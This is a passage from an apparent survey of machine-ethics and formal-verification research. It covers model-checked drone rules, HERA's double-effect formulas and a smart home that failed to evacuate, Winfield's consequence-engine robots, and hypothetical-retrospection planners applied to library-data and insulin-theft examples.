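Ethan's assumption that its ordinary plans are lawful rests on separate work on certification. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, formalised 23 properties for an agent flying a simulated aircraft. Eight came from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen came from interviews about airmanship, the unwritten good practice of a competent pilot. These four show how the team turned rules into properties:

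| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| Aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right. | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. |
| An aircraft may not taxi without permission. | If the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. |
| An aircraft may not fly within 500 feet of people, vehicles or structures without the aviation authority's written permission. | If a 500-foot alert sounds in flight, the agent eventually believes it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. |
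| The commander should check the fuel before taxiing. | If the agent orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level. |

The formula for the first rule doesn't include turning right. Webster and colleagues consider it adequate because the planner will calculate a route to the right once the agent changes phase. They used the same formula for two other rules, including the duty to take all possible measures against a collision. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a run in which the agent changes phase too late to miss the intruder would still satisfy the formula.

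The taxiing rule comes closest to the test of regulated action, because it makes an action depend on somebody's permission. But the property links two of the agent's beliefs, so an agent that mishears the control tower and believes it has clearance can taxi illegally without violating the property. The formal version of the 500-foot rule omits the rule's exception, so an aircraft with written permission to inspect a bridge at close range would still turn away. This errs on the side of safety, but it means the checker tested something different from the rule.

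Webster and colleagues state that they assume accurate sensors and a working planner and flight controls. To bring real distances into one of the proofs, they also built a simple physical model of a head-on encounter. They checked that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder as they varied its sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. With the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. Much of the gap arose because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. A realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the 500-foot minimum still held. A rule with a narrower margin might have held in the model but failed in the simulator.

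The strongest argument for this effort is a bug that simulation missed. One property required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading, so that it would never hold two at once. The model checker found a run in which an old reading stayed in memory, which could have led the agent to approve a route without enough fuel. The simulated flights never exposed the fault because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. Webster and colleagues traced the fault to one missing deletion, added it, and reran the check, which took nearly two hours and found no errors.

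### Double effect as five formulas

Ethan relies on a planner to label each plan, whereas other work computes an action's moral features from a causal model. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library that evaluates an action under several moral theories. If the results differ, a robot can hesitate and ask a person.

A HERA model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with an equation for each consequence that states what brings it about. The model also gives each action and consequence a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. It records which consequences the agent intends. HERA uses a "but-for" test of causation, in which one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

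One of HERA's theories is the doctrine of double effect, a stricter form of which guided Arkin's governor. The doctrine has its roots in Catholic theology, and HERA breaks it into five conditions, all of which an action must meet:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
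5. The utilities of the consequences add up to more than zero.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition with a care robot that must get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that its owners will send it to the junkyard if it fails. The lie gives him a false belief (utility −1) that motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). A utilitarian calculation, based only on total utility, permits the lie. The doctrine of double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means to his health. This result is useful for a robot that depends on people's consent, although the model represents his state of mind only as a yes-or-no variable with an assigned utility.

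The but-for test can also produce strange results. In another example, a crew can stop an overloaded boat from sinking by throwing the biggest passenger overboard. If they don't, he will drown with everybody else. Since he dies either way, throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA's version of the doctrine permits it. Few courts would accept that the crew had not caused his death.

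HERA does address one kind of normative uncertainty. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether baking people a cake or killing three of them is good. It starts with four models, one for each combination of answers, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It then watches people praise a cake and condemn a death, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. By the utilitarian standard, the probability that baking is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that killing is permissible falls to 0.2. This shows how a robot might learn what people value, but it would be a poor way to learn the law, since people praise illegal favours all the time. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work, and their causal models still needed an engineer to build them. (Other researchers have put the doctrine into a calculus with explicit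 beliefs and intentions.)

In 2021, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues placed HERA inside a BDI agent called Juno so that a model checker could examine its decisions (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*). Juno changes its moral model when the context changes. In their smart-home example, being able to see has value in the evening but none at night when everyone is asleep.

The smart home was tested in two versions, one utilitarian and one based on Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. The utilitarian house switches on a games console to quieten the children whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian house does so only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents.

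Dennis and colleagues then proved that both versions attempt an evacuation whenever they believe there is a fire. They did not report that proof for a version that used double effect.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher explained in 2024 what happened when they tried double effect. A fire has broken out after dark, and the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Their simplified model has four causal rules:

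- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. If nothing else carries a value, the totals are:

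| Choice | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everybody stays in danger | 0 |
| Lights only | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see to leave | 0 |
| Both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = +9 |

A utilitarian house would do both, but the double-effect house refused. Without the lights, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The lights being on was therefore a but-for cause of people being safe. Because it had negative utility, it counted as a bad means to a good end, which the fourth condition forbids. The total utility of +9 made no difference, because an action must pass all five conditions. According to the 2021 paper's description of Juno, an agent with no permissible action does nothing.

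In this model, as in the lying robot's, something with a value of −1 leads through two intermediate steps to something much better, and the formula forbids the action in both cases for the same reason. Most people would accept the verdict on the lie but find the one on the lights ridiculous. Deceiving Mr Smith wrongs him, whereas using some electricity is merely a cost, yet both have a value of −1. The doctrine's fourth condition only makes sense if a negative number stands for something like a wrong.

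Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions when they wrote the model. The printed version also has problems they don't mention. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, which breaks the second condition. It also leaves people's safety off the list of intended consequences, so the third condition fails too unless leaving the house has a positive value of its own.

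The builders of Juno could not agree on a satisfactory repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then cost nothing in themselves, and nobody's escape would depend on the electricity bill, so the fourth condition would hold. One could object that this reverses the physics, since the current makes the bulb glow. Both models describe the same house, fire and bulb, and the verdict changes only because they order cause and effect differently.

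A legal requirement could lead to the same mistake. Suppose the medication robot's designers assign a small negative value to storing health data, out of respect for privacy, and their model also requires a record for a dose to be lawful. Storing the record is then a bad means to a good end, which double effect forbids, so the robot can never hand over a tablet.

### Checking the rules as well as the reasoner

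The smart home program applied the five conditions correctly to the model it had, and a proof that it did so would have been sound. Such a proof cannot show that the conditions suit a house fire or that −1 is the right kind of number for a light bulb.

Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made by defenders of top-down systems, that a system is correct by construction if the people affected can read and approve its rules. The smart home's causal rules look like common sense, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people, particularly those without training in this kind of reasoning, would have approved them. The approach also presumes that somebody can supply a correct encoding, and in the 2021 paper's ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask who gets consulted about it and who gets left out.

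Dennis and Fisher propose two separate checks. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the plan ranked least bad. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield pursued this kind of verification for robots that use simulation to predict the results of their actions. The second check tests whether the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios. In a fire, the smart home had to evacuate its occupants by day or night, whatever else was happening. For the low-fuel aircraft, Dennis and Fisher added an empty field to the possible landing sites and checked every combination of sites. The aircraft was to land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

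The second check would catch the smart-home failure, and it is probably the more valuable of the two for law. But it requires someone to think of the scenario and know the right answer. That answer is obvious for a house fire, but may not exist yet for a statute that no court has interpreted. Decided cases are scenarios with official answers, so a builder could turn some of them into tests. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun standard scenarios after each change and flag any result that conflicts with ordinary ethics.

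*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can compare them with what they asked for. This could help with the 500-foot rule, where a lawyer would soon notice the missing exception. It would have helped less in the smart home, where each statement was plausible on its own and the problem was how they combined.

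*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) focuses on the labels instead. It combines fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with Petri nets, a mathematical notation for modelling how a process moves from one state to another. Together they can be used to specify and check ethical decisions based on risk, which Ethan's yes-or-no labels leave out.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want explicit ethical properties to guide both an AI model's development and its later choices. Their small demonstration program, like Ethan, compares two actions at the highest priority where their violations differ. It also reports ties so that a person can decide, and it lets designers mark some properties as hard. The program rejects an action that breaks a hard property whenever an alternative breaks none.

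Drechsler and Plump see an advantage in having no written exceptions. In one of their examples, a program with no emergency clause discloses confidential information in an emergency because preventing serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has priority 40. This is neat for ethics but a drawback for law. A legal exception may specify who can disclose the information, how much of it, and whom they must tell afterwards, details that a pair of priority numbers doesn't contain.

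Their proposals for rules about time are more useful for regulated actions. The proposed properties require authorisation before a dangerous action, deletion of personal data after a task, and help within a fixed number of steps after the system detects a threat to life. The last property sets a deadline, which "eventually" did not do in the aircraft work. For authorisation, a separate component would track whether a person had given valid approval, and the rule would check that component's output before each dangerous action. These proposals are still sketches, and the demonstration program judges single actions.

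Drechsler and Plump describe two other recent attempts to verify more than a ranking. Priya and Rao (2025) combined deontic logic with operators for time and used automated theorem proving to check properties such as fairness in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and in a system that predicts loan outcomes. Ghosh and Smith (2026) sorted an unmanned aircraft's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and used model checking to analyse its behaviour in changing surroundings. Both use legal concepts such as obligation and permission in the proof, whereas Ethan only ranked plans as better or worse.

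Drechsler and Plump write that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen specification and model of the world, and that a correct reasoner can still do the wrong thing if it predicts consequences badly. They also concede that a single strict order of priorities may be too rigid, and that real systems may need partial orders, thresholds and a way to handle uncertainty.

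## Robots that simulate what people will do

Somebody had to tell Ethan in advance which of its plans risked a collision, but Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that work this out by simulation. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) called the component that does this a consequence engine. It contains a simulator with models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. The engine runs the simulator for each action open to the robot and scores the resulting danger to everyone.

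In one illustration, a person walks towards a hole in the ground with a robot nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole. A governor that could only veto actions might have stopped the robot, but she would still have fallen.

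The rule does not always protect the robot. Suppose the person is in danger only if the robot turns right and hits her. Her scores then differ between actions, so the robot may choose any action that gives her a score of 0, including driving into the hole.

### Rescuing one robot and dithering between two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had the engine, and another stood in for the person. The second robot drove straight ahead, swerved around obstacles and could not detect the hole. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulator. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible destinations, looking 10 seconds ahead. It scored them with a weighted sum that included closeness to the goal and danger to each robot.

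When alone, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, drove into the stand-in's path and made it swerve away. This worked every time, but it depended on the stand-in avoiding obstacles, and a person who pushed past the robot would have fallen.

The team then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of the 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. Because the two were equally far from the hole, the engine gave neither priority, and the robot lost time trying to reach both. It succeeded when small chance differences in timing and position made one stand-in appear to be in danger first.

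Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but they left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. The law might settle the choice in some settings, since a carer usually owes more to her own patient than to a passer-by.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) applied the idea to Nao humanoid robots. Two tables marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. The robot guessed where the human stand-in was going from the direction the stand-in faced, then simulated walking to either table or to one of three points on the stand-in's predicted path. If an option left the stand-in in too much danger, the option's score depended only on that danger. Otherwise, the score combined the robot's own safety with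 its obedience to any order.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments. In one, the robot had no order to go to the dangerous table and avoided it. In another, it walked to the table because the stand-in told it to. In the other two, it stopped what it was doing to block the stand-in's path to danger, in one case despite an order to go elsewhere. They plotted five trials of each experiment but gave no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the robot was.

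### Comparing harms in order

A weighted sum can hide a bad trade. With badly chosen weights, a robot that gets much closer to its goal could score well even though it let somebody fall. The e-puck team had chosen weights that prevented this, but the priorities were buried in the arithmetic. In their 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that it compares harms in an explicit order:

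1. It simulates each action and lists who suffers what, such as "human, hole" or "robot, collision".
2. It gives each outcome a number for its severity and keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans.
3. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot.
4. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The third step closes the gap in the earlier rule by stopping the robot from driving into the hole for no reason. The second step still depends on the danger scores. With the scores from 2014, three people in minor collisions (12) would count as worse than one person in the hole (10). Dennis and colleagues also point out that the order is rigid, so the robot could not move slightly too close to someone even to save itself from destruction.

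They checked the engine in isolation with AJPF, the model checker used for Ethan. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of a fall or a collision for the human or the robot. That makes 16 sets of outcomes per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions. The check confirmed that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action does too. It also selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if every other action does the same or harms a human. As with Ethan, this proves that the engine follows its ranking, but the simulator's predictions could still be wrong.

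### A 23-in-32 chance of a fall

Dennis and colleagues also verified the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

They could not prove that nobody would ever fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall. This held for both humans, partly by luck. If both had been in danger and within reach at once, the robot would have had to abandon one, but in this grid the hole always cut off the second human whenever that might have happened.

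Ordinary model checking can show whether a fall is possible but not how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking gives each branch a probability and adds up the probabilities of the runs that end badly. Suppose a person is two steps from a hole, has an even chance of taking a step each second, and will be out of danger after three seconds. Of the eight equally likely sequences of stepping and waiting, four contain at least two steps, so the probability of a fall is 0.5.

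The checker PRISM did this calculation for the whole grid. The first human never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875. Dennis and colleagues traced the high figure to the robot's first move, which was always to the same far corner and left the hole in its way. The result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

A regulator who sets a maximum risk could use a method like this to check a design against the limit before anybody builds it. But the answer is exact only for the model. The grid results looked nothing like those from the e-pucks, mainly because a robot in the grid model can cross the arena in one step, whereas an e-puck has to drive across it.

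The robot also did not have these probabilities when it chose an action. The consequence engine predicts one future per action, so if someone is walking towards the hole but will probably turn aside, the engine treats the fall as certain. Repeating the simulation every half second helps, because the engine detects the turn soon after it happens. But like Ethan, it cannot weigh a small chance of a fall against a large chance of getting in somebody's way.

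### A controller that asks for better options

Trying 30 destinations works in a small arena, but a home has far too many options. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, designed a controller that looks for extra options only when it needs them. The robot's ordinary program proposes tasks, and an "ethical layer" simulates them. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the person's path. The first is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the others are further along the path.

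The layer then compares the tasks using Asimov's Three Laws, putting the person's safety first, obedience to orders second and the robot's own safety third. Bremner and colleagues used the laws only because they needed some set of rules to test the robot against. They acknowledge the laws' "obvious shortcomings", which include not specifying whom the robot should save when two people are in danger and it can save only one.

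The team repeated the four Nao experiments and added a fifth, in which the robot preferred to arrive early and wait for the stand-in. The robot behaved as intended in all five, though the paper describes only one representative trial of each. In the original rescue experiment, the simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong and the robot arrived from the side, but it still stopped the stand-in.

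An "ethical black box" keeps a timestamped record of positions, options, scores, beliefs and the rule behind each choice. After an accident, an investigator could use it to find out why the robot had blocked one point on the path and not another. The log would help with legal duties to keep records, but it contains only what the robot represents, so it would leave out what a person knew if the robot didn't represent that.

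Bremner and colleagues then used AJPF to check the comparison rules. Checking each of the three laws took under a minute with two tasks to compare. With three tasks, they gave up on the check after a week. They got an answer only after assuming that if the first task beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. Each check then took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states.

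They argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three. This isn't obviously right, since the rescue experiments compared five tasks, including the two from the ordinary program. The formula printed for the third law also swaps the danger to the person with the danger to the robot. Any program that obeyed the first law would satisfy that formula, so proving it would show nothing about self-preservation. The explanation in words is correct, so this is presumably a misprint, but a lawyer or an inspector could easily miss it.

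### Two people walking towards a hatch

All these robots predict people's movement from simple assumptions. Bremner and colleagues assume that people walk in a straight line towards an object, stop when the robot is within half a metre, and do not know which objects are dangerous.

The last assumption causes trouble when people have different beliefs about the same hazard. Suppose an electrician opens a floor hatch in the corridor of a care home, goes to fetch a torch, and walks back to climb down. Ten minutes later, a resident who does not know the hatch is open walks the same path at the same speed, facing the same way. The simulator receives the same inputs for both, so it predicts two falls and the robot blocks both people. This may save the resident's life, but it stops the electrician from doing her job. If the programmer assumed instead that people know about hazards, the robot would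 let both of them pass and the resident would fall.

A predictor trained on enough examples could learn to detect the difference, since the electrician might look down or slow as she nears the edge. That would probably help with hatches, but the cues may come too late. Some legal questions also depend on what a person believes, even when behaviour is identical. For example, a perfect prediction that a patient will swallow her tablet cannot establish whether she consented to it.

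A person in the robot's place would say, "Careful, the hatch is open." The resident would stop and the electrician would carry on. The robot can only choose where to walk, and its simulator cannot predict that a warning will change somebody's path by changing what she believes.

Researchers disagree about whether robots like these model minds. The review *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019) describes the Nao design as taking "agents' mental states" into account. Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) defines theory of mind as the ability to predict one's own actions and those of others, and by that definition the robots have a simple form of it. But the "internal states" that Vanderelst and Winfield simulate for the person are two numbers, one for her distance from danger and one for whether the robot followed her order. Neither number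 represents a belief, let alone a nested one such as what she thinks the robot will do next.

### Why a breach of consent does not show up in a simulation

A simulator can predict collisions because it computes where bodies will be, but consent, privacy and authority depend on things outside the physical scene. If the medication robot simulates a handover, the cup follows the same path to the bedside whether or not the prescription is still valid. A programmer could add a "prescription valid" entry to the model and penalise a handover without one, but the legal answer would then come from a database rather than from the simulation.

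Privacy is a partial exception. Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2018 that simulating how information spreads might be enough to find privacy risks on social media, but they doubted it would work for a small group such as a family and its health workers. If the robot mentions a new tablet in front of the patient's daughter, it is easy to predict that she will hear. But whether that breaches the patient's privacy depends on what the patient has agreed to share.

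In the 2017 experiments, the Nao robot also had no record of who was entitled to give it orders. It listened for one of two spoken sentences and changed its goal if it recognised either. In a care home, a nurse may be entitled to send the robot to another room when a visitor is not, though both would use the same words.

Regulated actions also depend on events well outside the 10 seconds that the e-puck engine simulated. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their 2015 version evaluates one action at a time and cannot detect when a harmless step will leave only bad options. The medication robot, for example, could lawfully carry the tablet to the bedroom and then find that its log is out of service.

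Some legal rules suit a simulator. Robohub's *on internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures* suggests that the engine could treat an action as bad if it violates a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers the safety of personal care robots. This should work for limits on speed or distance. But most legal requirements are duties, and Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* says that a robot with duty-based ethics is much harder to build than one that estimates consequences.

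In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed an architecture in which a separate "evidential reasoner" would assess each ethical feature of a situation and a central "arbiter" would weigh the results. Simulation could then handle safety while other components dealt with autonomy and privacy. They presented this as a plan for future work and said that the architecture solved none of the problems by itself.

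## Hypothetical retrospection for choices with uncertain outcomes

The Bristol robots predicted a single future for each action, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method that considers many, called hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines having chosen an option, pictures each important way it could turn out, and judges from each endpoint whether the choice was defensible given what it knew when it chose. Ideally, the agent finds an option it could defend whatever happened.

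Hypothetical retrospection differs from avoiding regret. Suppose the medication robot finds the compartment empty and the log blank, withholds a second tablet in case the patient has already taken the first, and later finds the first under the bed. Everyone may wish it had given her the second. But if a double dose is dangerous and a missed dose is not, withholding the tablet was right given the evidence at the time.

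The standard alternative is to maximise expected value. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly cure it (+90). Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely (+100) and the other will kill the patient (−100), and the doctor can't tell which is which. Drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Retrospection also favours drug A, because a doctor whose patient died from drug B could not explain why she hadn't prescribed A.

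Hansson objects that adding up outcomes weighted by their probability treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people the same as the certain death of one. The total also ignores who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. Because these factors matter in law, hypothetical retrospection looks promising for an agent that must obey the law.

### When an objection succeeds

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a program. An engineer supplies the possible actions and, for each one, its branches, which are the different sequences of events that could follow, with their probabilities. Each branch starts with an argument that the action was acceptable. The program then looks for objections from the branches of rival actions. An objection succeeds only if the answer to both of these questions is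 yes:

1. Did this branch break a moral principle that the rival branch did not?
2. Was this action more likely to break that principle than the rival action was?

Under a utilitarian theory, the program compares the utility of the branches, then the expected utility of the actions. Under a rule against causing harm, it checks which branch caused harm, then which action was more likely to cause it. The second comparison lets an agent defend an action that turned out badly on the grounds that the alternative had worse prospects. The program can apply several theories at once.

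An action's acceptability is the total probability of the branches against which no objection succeeds, and the program picks the action with the highest acceptability. Hansson instead suggested that if no option is fully defensible, the agent should pick the one whose most serious objection is mildest. The program takes into account how probable an objection is but not how serious it is, so if punctuality and safety are principles of equal standing, a 30 per cent chance of a late tablet counts for more than a 1 per cent chance of a fatal one.

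### A library that knows what other students borrowed

Kolker and colleagues demonstrated the program on an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test. The system has data showing that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book, and it can either use their data to recommend the book or ignore the data.

If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without, so it comes to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If the system ignores the book, the student has a 0.3 chance of passing. (One passage of the paper also gives 0.3 as the chance of failing, but the model requires 0.7, which a later passage uses.)

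The program's rules give these results for four sets of values:

| What counts | Expected utility: recommend | Expected utility: ignore | Acceptability: recommend | Acceptability: ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Passing (+1), plus a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

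In the first three rows, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. It always does so when it uses a single utilitarian theory and ordinary utilities, because no objection to that action can pass the second question. Hansson's complaints about expected value therefore still apply to a program that uses only that theory. Acceptability can also change abruptly, as in the third row, where a difference of 0.01 in expected utility raises the acceptability of ignoring the book from 0.3 to 1.

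Designers can also put some values in a higher class, which outweighs everything in the classes below. If "others finding out" is in the higher class, the 5 per cent chance of discovery determines the choice, however valuable the exam is. Ethan's ranks had the same drawback. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that a remote chance of a holiday could then justify giving up a lifetime of free apples.

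The last row adds a legal rule. Recommending the book misuses data in every branch and ignoring it never does, so the acceptability of recommending it is zero. The legal rule decides this case only because the breach is certain. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the medication robot's prescription has lapsed, and a 30 per cent chance that withholding the tablet will harm the patient. Handing over the tablet is open to a legal objection in 10 per cent of cases, so its acceptability is 0.9. Withholding it is open to a utilitarian objection in 30 per cent of cases, so its acceptability is 0.7. The robot therefore hands over the tablet.

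The model also includes little about what other people know or think. It treats "others find out" as a yes-or-no event and counts the data as misused whenever the system recommends the book. It doesn't record whether the students had agreed to this use of their borrowing history, or what they thought they were agreeing to.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Nobody would know that the chance of discovery is 0.05. Kolker and colleagues let designers replace numbers with words based on a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. "Probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5.

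This helps with rough estimates, but the best choice can differ within a single probability range. Suppose discovery lowers utility by 5 and will "almost certainly not" happen, which puts its probability between 2 and 12 per cent. At 2 per cent, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, which is higher than 0.30. At 12 per cent, its expected utility is 0.54 − 0.60 = −0.06, which is lower. The paper does not explain how the program should choose in such a case, and its algorithm adds and subtracts single numbers.

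Philosophers disagree about how to choose when probabilities are given as a range like this. On one view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no definite fact about which option the agent should choose. On another, the agent may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, which here means either option. On a third, an attitude to ambiguity, such as caution, determines the choice. An agent could also ignore probabilities and compare the worst cases it cannot rule out.

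### From one choice to a plan

Like the Bristol robots, the 2023 program judges one action at a time. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended retrospection to sequences of actions. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Normally, each step earns a numerical reward and the agent maximises the expected total. Their Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process replaces the reward with several kinds of moral information. It has eight parts:

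- a set of states, *S*, and a set of actions, *A*;
- a function, *P*, giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another;
- a starting state, *s*₀, and a horizon, *H*, which is the number of steps before the problem ends;
- a set of moral considerations, *C*, each of which specifies what matters about a step and how to combine it with probabilities and later steps;
- a set of moral theories, *M*, each of which uses considerations to decide when an objection succeeds;
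- a ranking of the theories, *L*, in which ties are allowed.

The consideration for utility is a number, and the planner adds up expected values as usual. For an absolute legal rule, the consideration is either true or false. A plan counts as breaking the law if any step with a probability above zero breaks it, even if every later step is legal.

A plan, or policy, specifies an action for every state and time the agent might reach. The planner first searches outwards from the starting state, using estimates of moral worth to decide which states to explore. It discards partial plans that are no better than a rival on any consideration and worse on at least one. It then lists every way each surviving plan could play out and applies the two questions to these histories. A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that it will end up open to objection, counted separately for each theory. The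 planner chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

This could suit regulated actions, since a designer could mark a handover with no later record as a breach. But the planner needs a definite probability for every transition, so it is even less able to handle unknown probabilities than the 2023 program. It also calculates the whole plan in advance, so it can account for a broken log only if someone has included one as a possible state.

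### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The test case, an old one in ethics, involves Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

In a small version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and each hour without insulin carries a 0.6 chance of death. If he waits, he survives with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with a probability of 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. With each death valued at −10, the expected utilities are:

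- waiting: 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4
- stealing: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

A utilitarian theory favours stealing, and an absolute rule against theft favours waiting. If the theory and the rule rank equally, waiting is open to objection in the 84 per cent of cases in which Hal dies. Stealing is open to a legal objection in every case, so its non-acceptability is 1. In a direct comparison, Hal should therefore wait.

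The computer experiments used a longer version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. He has a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way. At Carla's house he must search for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. Once he has taken it, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step. Separate theories look after Hal's life and Carla's. Kolker and colleagues report these results:

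| Theories and ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal | Steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 77.0 |

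The ban on stealing made the planner's figure worse but left the theft in place. It added 0.237 − 0.109 = 0.128, which seems to be simply the probability that the theft happens. Hal has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Leaving the larger sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, so the theft goes uncompensated with a probability of 0.3 × 0.128 ≈ 0.038. Adding that to 0.109 gives the 0.147 in the last row. (The published results list Carla's life one rank lower in that run, but the figure is what equal ranks would produce.)

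The prohibition on theft therefore determines the choice in the small version but is outweighed in the large one. In the small version, a theft was certain if Hal chose to steal. In the large one, he usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything, so the legal objection to trying is weak, whereas waiting means almost certain death. This is an odd way to treat a prohibition, since courts don't generally regard a burglary as more acceptable when the burglar was unlikely to reach the safe.

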